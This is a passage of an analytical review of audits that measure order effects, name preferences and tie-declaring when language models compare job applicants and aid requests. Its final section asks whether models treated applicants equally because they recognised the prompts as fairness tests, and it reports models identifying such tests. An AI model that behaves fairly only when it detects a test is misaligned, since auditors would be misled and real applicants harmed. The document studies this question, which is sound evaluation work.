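Yin and colleagues illustrate a fragile preference with numbers. Suppose a model scores applicant A at 5 and applicant B at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. When A comes first, the model compares 5.2 with 5.1 and picks A. When B comes first, it compares 5.3 with 5 and picks B. At temperature 0, each applicant wins once, although B scores higher before the 0.2 is added.

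Temperature 1 adds noise, which the example represents as a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first applicant's value. When a is listed first, a wins if 5.2 plus the noise is at least 5.1, so the noise must be −0.1 or higher. The noise range is 0.8 wide and 0.5 of it meets this condition, so the probability is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When b is listed first, b wins if the noise is −0.3 or higher, which has a probability of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

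Over both orders, b wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 62.5% of the time. The noise has exposed a preference that the order had concealed.

The same calculation works for other values. If the gap between the applicants is d, the bonus for coming first is β and the noise runs from −w to w, the better applicant's share over both orders is

1/2 + d/(2w).

The bonus cancels out because it helps each applicant equally often, but only while the noise is wide enough to change the result in both orders, which requires β + d ≤ w. If the bonus is so large that the first-listed applicant always wins, each applicant again wins 50% of the time and the test shows no difference between them.

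In this example, order can overturn a preference only if the gap between two applicants is smaller than the bonus. The employer therefore never loses more than the bonus in any one choice, although the applicant who is passed over loses the whole job.

### How often a preference appeared

Yin and colleagues applied the test to twelve pairs of colours, one for each model and tier, with 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1. In eight pairs, one colour won significantly more often. Most of the gaps were small, such as 55% to 45%, but three were too large to plausibly be due to chance. The largest gap was Llama 3 8B's preference for hot pink over burgundy, 65% to 35%.

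The count of eight is slightly too high. The p-values match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, but there was no advance prediction of which colour should win. An ordinary two-sided test reduces the count to seven.

The résumé test is more relevant to hiring, and its results were weaker. To limit the influence of names, Yin and colleagues used two names the models had shown little preference between, Ashley Williams and Emily Smith. For each pair of résumés, they ran each of the four combinations of name and order 150 times, again making 600 comparisons. One résumé won significantly more often in five of the twelve pairs, and four of those five results would remain significant after correcting for testing twelve pairs.

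The paper's text mentions one résumé that was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival, but no pair in the paper's table has that ratio. The most lopsided pair, from Llama 3 8B's Mediocre tier, split 66% to 34%, nearly two to one, and the next three each split 57% to 43%.

The effect sizes for résumés and colours are not comparable, because the paper switches between the two versions of Cohen's h. A 57–43 split between résumés therefore has the same h, 0.28, as a 64–36 split between colours.

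The models may still have had a preference in the seven résumé pairs without a significant result. With 600 comparisons, a résumé has to win about 54% of the time to reach significance, so the test would usually miss a smaller preference. Five of the seven pairs also come from tiers in which one position had won at least 89% of the choices at temperature 1. An order effect that strong pulls both résumés' win rates towards 50%, even if the model prefers one of them. The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini's Best tier, where the first-listed applicant had won all 192 choices and the two résumés then split their wins 50–50.

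### What a lean at temperature 1 means

Yin and colleagues conclude that order effects can lead a model to choose strictly inferior options. "Inferior" here can only mean less preferred by the model, because nobody else judged which résumé in a pair was better, and the pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard to separate. A model's preference can be far from merit. In the colour comparisons, for example, Claude 3 Haiku chose black over hot pink for a child's room 61% of the time.

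Newer models have steady preferences even when neither option has more merit. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, to choose between two numbers from 0 to 999 or two first names. They used 50 wordings of the question, presented the options in both orders and set the temperature to 1. The models chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons, and they favoured names that were popular for babies born in 2020. Larger numbers are not better than smaller ones here, so a 70% preference can be real without reflecting quality.

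A model might lean toward one résumé for many similar reasons, such as its phrasing, its layout or a familiar employer. Another could be that a language model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines choices in which one of the texts came from a language model, and finds that the choosing models share a preference for that text, whichever model wrote it. If only one applicant had used a chatbot, the test could detect a "fragile preference" for the chatbot's prose.

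Another problem with the utility example is that it assumes every applicant gets the same bonus for coming first. Suppose the model values a and b equally, at 5, but coming first adds 0.1 to a and 0.3 to b. With a first, a wins if the noise is at least −0.1, which has a probability of 0.625. With b first, b wins if the noise is at least −0.3, which has a probability of 0.875. These probabilities are the same as in the original example, and at temperature 0 the first-listed applicant again wins every time. No number of repetitions could show whether the model prefers b or only gives b a larger bonus for coming first.

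Unequal bonuses are quite plausible. The study mainly found that the order effect changes with the content of the résumés and even reverses between tiers, so it could also differ somewhat between two résumés in the same tier.

The test also assumes that a higher temperature adds noise without changing what the model prefers. The evidence for this is fairly good. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on six traits, with the order counterbalanced. Its rankings were almost identical at temperatures from 0 to 1, with average rank correlations of at least 0.976. But the rankings did differ between contexts in which the model might be used, so a preference measured with one hiring prompt might disappear with another.

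Yin and colleagues show that the order of two résumés can hide a model's consistent tendency to favour one of them, so order can do more than break ties at random. Testing whether that tendency follows the applicants' qualifications requires pairs in which one applicant is known to be better.

The study also cannot show how common fragile preferences are among ordinary applicants, because its pairs were selected for closeness. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* gives a rough idea of how often order decides the winner in other tasks. Across 27 runs, the share of items whose winner depended on the order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Those items would have included both ties and overturned preferences.

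### Preferences for particular names

The models also preferred some names to others within the same ethnic group, such as Claude 3 Haiku's 64% preference for Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris. Yin and colleagues chose this pair because the names had been at opposite extremes in the lists of three, so most pairs would probably show a smaller gap.

In the lists of three, each of 30 names appeared 96 times at temperature 1 and would have won about 32 times by chance. With Claude 3 Haiku, Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Megan Anderson 61, while Andrew Harris won 9 times and Nicole Harris 8. Each name came with an address and other personal details, so Yin and colleagues ran further comparisons that swapped only the names.

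When GPT-4o-mini chose from lists of three, the order effect probably evened out how often each name won. Every name won between 26 and 38 times, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign of minimal name bias, but random choices would have produced more variation about 9,997 times in 10,000. Each name spent a third of its appearances in each place, so if a model always picked the middle applicant, every name would win exactly 32 times, regardless of any preference among names. In lists of two, where Yin and colleagues gathered more comparisons, GPT-4o-mini did show a slight preference among the men's names, with Brandon Lewis at the top and Andrew Harris at the bottom.

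A name can also turn a fragile preference into a robust one. Yin and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which résumé X, under the name Brandon Lewis, beats résumé Y, under the name Charles Wilson, in both orders. When the names are swapped, whichever résumé comes first wins. Across both name assignments, X wins 75% of the comparisons at temperature 0, although neither assignment produces a 75–25 split on its own. This is why the résumé results at temperature 0 did not all fall at 0%, 50% or 100%, as the colour results almost did.

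Names, like gender, generally had less influence than order in this study. They matter for the test because a preference for a name is another bias unrelated to qualifications. Such preferences can also persist in newer models, as Blumer and colleagues found when they compared first names without résumés. In their comparisons, order had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the first-presented name 82% of the time, and little effect on the other four models, which did so 51% to 57% of the time.

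### Repeating the test on current models

An auditor can no longer run the full test on some leading models, because their developers have removed control of the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says requests must omit the temperature whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit it. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Open-weight models still allow both settings, and GPT-6.1 Terra should too when its reasoning is turned off.

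Repeated sampling still works as a diagnostic without temperature 0, provided the answers vary from run to run. The auditor gives the model each order many times and counts the wins separately for each order. In the utility example, a wins 62.5% of the time when a comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when b comes first. The usual winner changes with the order, and this stands in for the missing temperature 0 result. Overall, b wins 62.5% of the time, which shows that the model leans toward b. If the same applicant usually wins in both orders, the preference is stronger than the order effect.

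An auditor needs roughly 800 choices between the same two applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 lean at the usual 5% significance level.

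## Choices in which one applicant is better qualified

When two applicants are equally qualified, neither choice is a mistake, so matched pairs can show that order changes the winner but not how often it makes an employer lose the better applicant. The net order share of 27% in Rozado's hiring audit can't be applied to pairs in which one applicant is clearly better, because the gap in qualifications might outweigh the order effect in nearly all of those pairs or in hardly any. An auditor can find out only by knowing beforehand which applicant is better.

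Suppose the auditor knows this, and a model makes a forced choice on each pair in both orders. Let s₁ be the share of pairs in which the stronger applicant wins from first place, and s₂ the share in which the stronger applicant wins from second place. The model's accuracy is the average of the two. A weaker applicant in first place wins 1 − s₂ of the time, so the first-listed share is (s₁ + 1 − s₂)/2, and the net order share works out as

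2p − 1 = s₁ − s₂.

If s₁ is 90% and s₂ is 70%, accuracy is 80% and the net order share is 20%. The employer gets the worse applicant 10% of the time when the better one comes first and 30% of the time when the better one comes second.

### Building résumés with a known ranking

Castleman and colleagues introduced a way to build such pairs for language models. They compare two applicants only if one has every relevant qualification that the other has, plus at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether a degree outweighs two years of experience. They avoided using past hiring decisions or human ratings as the standard because the people behind those could have been wrong or biased.

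The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from postings on Greenhouse, mostly for technology companies. For each description, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. It then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of résumés, in case models favoured their own writing.

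Nine models then compared the résumés in random order. Each model had to write a justification of one or two sentences and then answer "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN", abstaining only if the applicants were equally qualified. The prompt also included an instruction not to favour the first candidate "simply because they appear first".

The table shows how often each model chose the stronger résumé. Each range covers the two sets, and the last column gives estimates based on the published error rates.

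| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Weaker résumé chosen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | under 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | about 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | about 2% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | about 1% |
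| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | about 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | about 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | about 18% |

Most errors were abstentions, in which the model called the applicants equal. For the median model, abstentions made up 93% of errors, and choices of the weaker applicant made up the other 7%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker applicant in 65% of its errors.

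Castleman and colleagues don't report whether order had an effect, because they randomised it to keep it out of the results. But their figures put an upper limit on any effect. About half the pairs had the stronger résumé first, so even if every wrong choice came from the same order, the weaker résumé would have won at most twice as often in that order as it did overall. That limit is under 2% for the three best models, about 4% or less for the next five, and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B.

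Order could more easily have turned a win into a tie. If the average accuracy is A, s₁ and s₂ can differ by at most 2(1 − A), because neither can exceed 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap could be anywhere from zero to 20 percentage points when the résumés were one qualification apart, and from zero to 2 points when they were three apart.

### How certain the ranking is

A ranking built this way can still be debatable. In one pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which Castleman and colleagues count as an error. But the qualification at issue was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a reader could reasonably have treated the two applicants as equal.

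The researchers checked a sample of 54 unequal pairs and 26 reworded ones by hand, removed four with minor errors, and filtered out pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. These removals changed accuracy by at most 3 points for any model. They then repeated the test with real résumés posted on Reddit, adding and removing qualifications as before. Accuracy for software engineers fell by 9 points on average, almost entirely because the models abstained more. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate accuracy for real applicants, whose résumés contain much more that is irrelevant to the comparison.

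### Fourteen jobs in India

Roy and colleagues used the same approach in November 2026 and, unlike Castleman's group, measured the effect of order directly. They took 14 job descriptions from public recruitment material in India, covering information technology, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. GPT-5.6 put the descriptions in a standard format and, for each job, wrote a baseline résumé with only the required qualifications.

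For each job, the researchers picked three required qualifications to remove from the baseline résumé and three preferred ones to add. A backend software engineer's résumé, for instance, could lose its evidence of work with SQL databases or gain a line about Docker, a tool for packaging software. Removing one or more of the three required qualifications gives seven versions, and adding one or more of the three preferred ones gives another seven. With the baseline, each job had 15 résumés, for 210 in total.

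Fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and pairs of résumés that differed by one qualification. They agreed with the intended ranking about 80% of the time (the paper gives 81% in one place and 79.6% of 186 judgements in another). They saw the edited text highlighted, which made the difference easier to spot than it would be for a recruiter.

Experts agreed with the intended ranking in 80% of their judgements, which supports it on average, but in the other fifth they rejected the order or saw no difference. A model that disagrees with the ranking in some of the closest pairs is not necessarily wrong. This uncertainty weakens claims about how often the worse applicant wins, but not the evidence that order matters, because a choice that depends on which résumé comes first is inconsistent whichever applicant is better.

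The four models were MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, all open-weight. Roy and colleagues ran them at temperature 0 and evaluated each résumé 20 times. Repeats at that temperature add little evidence, so the results depend mainly on the 14 baseline résumés from which all the others are derived.

### The stronger résumé wins more often from second place

When comparing two résumés, the models could name the stronger candidate or declare a tie. All four chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so "58% more" and DeepSeek-V4-Pro "45% more". When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time.

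The 58% could be a difference in percentage points or a relative increase, and the appendix does not settle which. If it is in percentage points, Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé at most 42% of the time when it was listed first, because the share when it was listed second cannot exceed 100%. If it is a relative increase, a share just under 50% when listed first would correspond to just under 79% when listed second.

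Under either reading, Nemotron-3-Ultra's accuracy over both orders was no more than 71%, and by the same reasoning DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was below 73%. The older DeepSeek 3.1 averaged 84% on résumés that Castleman and colleagues built in much the same way. A newer model is unlikely to be worse at reading résumés, so something in the set-up, such as the prompt or how readily the models declared ties, probably made the comparison harder.

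Roy and colleagues conclude that these two models are more likely to select the weaker résumé when it comes second, but the figures they discuss don't establish this, because the models could also declare a tie. If the stronger résumé wins 40% of the time when it comes first, the weaker one might win the other 60%, or it might win 5% while the model declares a tie in the remaining 55%. The second possibility is a serious one because eight of the nine models in Castleman's group's study abstained far more often than they chose the weaker résumé.

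If the model declares a tie, a recruiter can look at both résumés again, but if it picks the weaker applicant, the better one may be rejected without anyone noticing. To show which happened, an auditor would have to report wins, losses and ties separately for each order of the résumés.

### Four applicants in every order

Roy and colleagues also gave the models four résumés at a time and asked which applicant should go on to the next round. They used all 24 possible orders, so each résumé appeared in each position six times, once for each arrangement of the other three.

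The strongest résumé was chosen more often than any other, so qualifications did affect the choice. But it was most likely to be chosen when it was listed last, and less likely the closer it was to the top. The pattern was the same whether the résumés differed in the required qualifications they lacked or in the preferred qualifications added to them.

This is good evidence that being last was itself an advantage in these lists. With only two applicants, a model might treat the first and second differently for some reason specific to pairs. A steady rise from the top to the bottom of a list of four is harder to explain that way.

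### Scores for single résumés

For the four question types that use a single résumé, Roy and colleagues checked how the model's average judgement moved when they changed the qualifications. The table gives the share of the 14 jobs where it moved in the right direction, first after they removed three required qualifications and then after they added three preferred ones.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
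|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% / 14% | 71% / 21% | 93% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% / 29% | 100% / 71% | 100% / 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% / 0% | 71% / 14% | 100% / 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% / 0% | 93% / 29% | 100% / 100% |

Scores from 0 to 100 reflected the qualifications best. The low figures for additions in the first column are partly unavoidable, because a model that already shortlists the baseline résumé every time cannot shortlist a better one more often. The results for removals are more worrying, since removing three qualifications that the employer required lowered Nemotron-3-Ultra's shortlisting rate in only 2 of the 14 jobs.

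The test is lenient in that it compares averages over 20 evaluations and counts any movement in the right direction, however small. An employer who asks for one score might see no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. Some of the estimated effects were also in the wrong direction. For the backend engineer, removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 2 points.

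The scores also meant different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The first two models would therefore usually shortlist a résumé they scored at 65, while the other two would usually reject one with that score. Even the best cutoff reproduced the decisions imperfectly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the agreement rates for shortlisted and rejected résumés) of 78% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 99% for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

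Poor calibration is a problem for an employer who sets one cutoff and later switches models. It matters less when the employer uses a single model to choose between two applicants, since only the difference between their scores counts. None of these cutoffs is evidence that a score predicts job performance, because the comparison is between two answers from the same model.

Scoring applicants separately doesn't guarantee good choices either, because irrelevant features other than order can still affect the scores. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* used 102 invented applicants for 17 occupations, at three levels of competence. Six small open models scored each résumé alone, and the better applicant got the higher score in only 55% to 78% of pairs under each model's best prompt format. Changing the wording or layout but not the qualifications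 changed the outcome in 29% to 46% of comparisons, counting changes to or from a tie.

### Why the 2025 audits found primacy

Roy and colleagues found a recency effect, whereas Rozado's audit found a primacy effect. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

| | Rozado | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 models of early 2025 | 4 newer open-weight models |
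| Applicants | Two different CVs of similar quality | Versions of one résumé with qualifications added or removed |
| Ties | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Temperature | Random, from 0 to 1 | 0 |

No study has changed these one at a time to explain the reversal, but there is some evidence on each of the first three.

Changing only the model can reverse the direction of the order effect. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models compared chatbot answers instead of job applicants. The models compared each of 500 answers with a fixed alternative twice, once with the answer as Response A and once as Response B. Each verdict ranged from +2, a strong win for Response A, to −2, a strong win for Response B, with 0 for a tie.

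If q is the model's average preference for a given answer and b is its lean towards Response A, the average verdict is q + b in one order and −q + b in the other, so b is the mean of the two. It was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, a lean towards Response B, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, a strong lean towards Response A. The inputs and wording were identical, so the difference must come from the models. The test does not show whether a model's lean is due to the position of the response or the letter that labels it.

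Gondara and colleagues used language models to compare every pair of answers in sets of four once, always showing the earlier-listed answer as Response A. Without an order effect, the answer in each position would be expected to rank highest in 25% of sets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the last-listed answer highest in 44.6% of sets. Nemotron-3-Nano favored the first-listed answer, ranking it highest in 67.5%.

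Models from the same developer can favour different positions. Nemotron-3-Nano favoured the first answer, while the larger Nemotron-3-Ultra favoured the second résumé. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the first applicant in Rozado's audit, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured the second in the Indian audit. The preference may have changed between DeepSeek generations, but the tasks also differed, and nobody appears to have tested both generations on the same résumés.

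Applicant quality is another possible explanation, since Yin and colleagues found primacy among strong résumés and recency among weak ones. Rozado's CVs were close to excellent, while a résumé with only the required qualifications may look just adequate. The lists of four partly test this. Last place had the advantage both when the résumés had lost qualifications and when they had gained them, so quality did not reverse the effect within that range. But the range was narrow and included no outstanding applicants.

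The role of the applicants' closeness in quality is harder to assess. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* links small quality gaps to strong order effects. That link would explain a weaker effect among unequal applicants, but not one in the opposite direction. When Roy and colleagues discuss their pair results, they do not separate résumés that differ by one qualification from those that differ by three, so their discussion does not show whether a larger gap reduced the recency effect.

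The way these pairs are built may matter more than how close the two applicants are. Both résumés come from the same original, so most of the second repeats the first. The stronger applicant's extra qualification appears as new text if that résumé comes second, but if it comes first, the model has to detect that the qualification is missing from the other. When filling in a checklist for a single résumé, all four models reliably marked added qualifications as present, but they detected missing ones at rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

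This explanation is untested, and one result counts against it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best at noticing missing qualifications but still showed a large order effect. Comparisons with the stronger résumé first could distinguish this explanation from a simple preference for second place. A model that overlooks missing qualifications should declare more ties in that order, while one that prefers second place should choose the weaker résumé.

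Allowing ties could have contributed, but it would turn primacy into recency only if ties replaced wins for the option shown first more often than wins for the option shown second. Allowing ties also does not eliminate order effects between unequal options. When Gondara and colleagues had the models compare an answer with itself, DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 99.6%, but both leaned towards Response B when the answers differed.

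The effect of the prompt has been studied least. Castleman and colleagues tried three wordings and found that accuracy varied by about 4 points on average, but all three wordings warned against favouring the first candidate. Such a warning could reduce primacy or push a model too far towards the second candidate. They did not test a prompt without the warning, so their results cannot show which it does.

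## What happens when the model may declare a tie

As Vohra and Ravikiran argue, when a model must choose between identical applications, their order is the only systematic influence on its answer. Requiring a choice can therefore create an order effect that would not exist if the model could declare a tie.

Models do declare ties when they are allowed to. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) reports a test outside hiring in which five models judged 1,000 comparisons under several instructions. When the instruction did not let them abstain, the models picked a side every time. Under another instruction, they declined to pick a side in 82% to 94% of the comparisons.

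### What forced choices leave open

Suppose applicant X beats applicant Y in 60% of forced choices. If the model had been free to declare ties, it might still have chosen X 60% of the time and Y 40%, or it might have chosen X 6% of the time and Y 4%, and declared a tie in the other 90%. In both cases, X gets 60% of the verdicts that name a winner. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that an auditor cannot tell such cases apart using forced choices, no matter how many the auditor collects.

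Reversing the order does reveal the order effect. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, each possible verdict has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all three. When X comes first, the weights are

X wins: e^(θ+β), tie: e^τ, Y wins: e^(−θ−β).

Here θ is the preference for X, β is the advantage of coming first, and τ is the tendency to declare a tie. The tie parameter τ cancels out of the odds of X against Y, and the logarithm of those odds is 2θ + 2β when X comes first and 2θ − 2β when Y comes first. So θ is a quarter of the sum of these two logarithms, and β is a quarter of their difference.

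For two equal applicants θ is zero, so the first-listed applicant wins e^(2β) times as often as the second-listed one. In Rozado's forced-choice audit that ratio was 1.74. If β stayed the same while the model became readier to tie, the results would change like this:

| Ties | First-listed applicant wins | Second-listed applicant wins | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.5% | 36.5% | 27.0 |
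| 80% | 12.7% | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| 94% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 |

The lean towards the first place is equally strong in every row, but it decides far fewer cases in the last one.

A quite different model would also choose the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time. It might treat the applicants as equal in 27% of the pairs, choose the first-listed one in all of those, and split the rest evenly between first and second. Allowing ties would then remove the order effect completely. To find out which description is closer to the truth, an auditor has to allow ties and check whether order still affects the remaining verdicts.

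### Lukk's aid requests

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit provides such a check, although they designed it to test a finding about race. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to signal race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants, and there was no detectable gap for Black claimants. The same models could seem to favour or penalise minorities, depending on whether they rated or ranked the requests.

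The ranking prompt required a strict order, even in lists where the requests were identical except for the names. The models usually complied, but they gave claimants equal ranks in 6.8% of the lists that differed only in race and 13.6% of those that differed only in gender. When the requests also contained different stories, ties appeared in only 0.06% of the race lists and 2.4% of the gender lists.

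In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants and could give equal shares. The median model split the money equally in every list where the claimants differed only in race or only in gender. When their stories also differed, it split the money equally in 2% of the race lists and 28% of the gender lists. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

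### Five current models with ties allowed

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal that Lukk found extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented applications in each field, put 40 names on them and sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5 and made yes-or-no decisions about them. They also ranked applications in lists of four, and the ranking prompt permitted equal ranks "if applications warrant equal priority".

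The models declared a tie on every list that contained one application under four names signalling different races. They also declared a tie on every list in which the names came from a single group and only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. They never declared a tie on the remaining lists, which the researchers call disguised. In these, the four applications came from four levels of quality, and each race appeared equally often at every level and in every position in the list.

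There was no order effect among identical applications. The first-listed applicant's gain of 0.11 places came entirely from the disguised lists, where it was equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine. The models could have declared a tie in those lists but did not. Order must therefore do more than break ties between applicants a model rates as equal. Roy and colleagues also allowed ties and found a recency effect in pairs of unequal résumés, which supports the same conclusion.

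The gain from coming first was 0.094 standard deviations of the ranks, about twice the largest demographic effect in the same lists, 0.049. Vohra and Ravikiran do not claim that order reliably mattered more, because the 95% interval for the difference of 0.045 runs from −0.167 to 0.057, which includes zero.

The interval extends much further below the estimate than above it because the demographic figure is the largest of twelve. When the researchers resampled their lists to measure the uncertainty, chance tended to inflate the largest figure in each new sample. This biases the comparison against the order effect. The data support the weaker conclusion that order mattered about as much as any demographic cue in the study, or more.

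### Which racial gaps the data exclude

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 demographic comparisons, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. An imprecise audit could miss a real gap, so they checked the audit's precision in two ways.

First, they planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and ran the usual analysis. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the confidence intervals for both included zero. The method therefore detects large gaps reliably but can miss gaps as small as those in dispute.

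The second check was an equivalence test, which measures whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The researchers set the limit in advance at 0.067 places, the largest racial gap in Lukk's rankings. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval had to lie within that distance of zero.

The original 150 disguised hiring lists were too few, because they could rule out only gaps above 0.174 places. The researchers report that they added 600 lists after seeing this result. With all 750, the estimated gap was 0.008 places, and the data ruled out any gap above 0.052. For hiring, the test therefore excludes a gap as large as 0.067.

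The audit used no extra lists for lending or triage. The smallest ranking gaps it could reliably detect in those fields were 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, about 2 and 3.5 times the limit. A gap the size Lukk found could therefore go undetected there, so the null result for ranking is conclusive only in hiring. The rating estimates are more precise and exclude an advantage of the published size in all three fields.

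Even the hiring result is narrow. The equivalence test compared Black and white applicants, but its limit of 0.067 came from the gap between Asian and white claimants. The test rules out a penalty of that size for Black applicants, for whom Lukk had already found no ranking penalty.

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that forcing a strict order could have caused part of the reversal. They recalculated the Asian–white gap from the released data and got 0.050 places in lists that differed only in names and 0.075 in lists with different stories. If the models had tied the requests in every names-only list, the first gap would have been zero. Allowing ties would probably have changed the second gap very little, because the models almost never tried to tie requests with different stories. The forced ranking therefore explains at most part of the reversal.

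### The same résumés with ties forbidden and allowed

Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties, so they could not measure how forcing a choice would have affected their models. Chen and Xiao tested nine open-weight models both with and without the option of a tie. They used 31 versions of each of 20 résumés, 620 in total. One version left out the section on activities and interests. In the other 30, that section suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, some more openly than others.

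Across 41,717 comparisons, the instructions forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. When a tie was possible, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. The strong primacy described earlier appeared only when ties were forbidden.

This is the most direct evidence that an instruction can produce primacy, because the models and the résumés stayed the same. The tied résumés were not identical, since one in each pair had a section that the other lacked.

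Forbidding ties also produced what looked like severe discrimination. When the models compared other applicants with those whose résumés suggested an Anglo background, they chose the others at 39% of the Anglo rate, a selection ratio of 0.39. By a common rule of thumb in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 can be evidence of discrimination. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare ties.

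Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious and attribute it to position and format. If every pair appeared in both orders, position alone could not produce the ratio, because the advantage of coming first would help each group equally. They used both orders when comparing résumés with and without the extra section, but do not say whether they did so in the comparisons with Anglo résumés.

The forced choice may instead have magnified a tiny preference. When the models scored résumés separately from 0 to 100, any shared difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. If a model rates one résumé a tenth of a point above another, it can pick that résumé every time when forced to choose, but will probably call the two equal when allowed to declare a tie. The ratio of 0.39 would then show the right direction of the preference but greatly exaggerate its size.

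Models do not always declare a tie when they are allowed to. *Small Changes, Big Impact* used a similar design, in which 18 models compared a résumé that had a section on languages, activities and hobbies with one that did not. With a tie counted as half a win, the models' average win rates for résumés with the section were typically about 10 points away from 50%. A gap of 10 points means that wins and losses differed by 20 points, so at least a fifth of the verdicts named a winner. The added languages may have contributed to the difference from Chen and Xiao's results, since Chen and Xiao kept the stated language the same in every résumé, but the two studies also used different models.

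Tie rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of software engineers' résumés that described the same qualifications in different words. The share of correct ties ranged from 18% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers rephrased the prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B's share rose from 37% to 89%. When a language model rephrased it, Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 95% to 72%.

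### No preference, or a recognised test

The ties could mean that the models had no real preference and appeared to have one only because they were forced to choose. But a list of identical applications under four different names is also an obvious test for bias, and models may have learned to treat everyone equally in such tests.

Lukk leans towards the second explanation for the equal split of the money, because the models stopped splitting it equally once the stories differed. He also allows that the prompts may have resembled bias tests in the training data, or that equal treatment was the right answer. In another set of lists, the requests differed only in the cause of the need, such as a layoff or missed shifts due to drinking, and the median model split the money equally in just 3% of these lists. So the models did not treat everyone equally in every transparent experiment. But a donor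 might reasonably care about the cause of a need, so this result does not show what models do when the only difference is irrelevant.

The hobby lists in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit are a better control, because hobbies are irrelevant to the decision but are not a protected characteristic. The models declared ties between those lists just as often as between the ones that differed in race. This counts against the idea that they declared ties only to hide a racial preference.

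However, it does not rule out that the models recognized the purpose of the requests. In a new session, the researchers showed each model the requests it had received earlier and asked what they were for. In one version the model chose from five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and in the other it answered in its own words.

| What differed within the list | Lists tied | "Fairness test" chosen from the options | Described as a fairness or bias test unprompted |
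|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality and race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The hobby lists looked like fairness tests to the models too. Identical content and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the audit cannot show which led to the ties.

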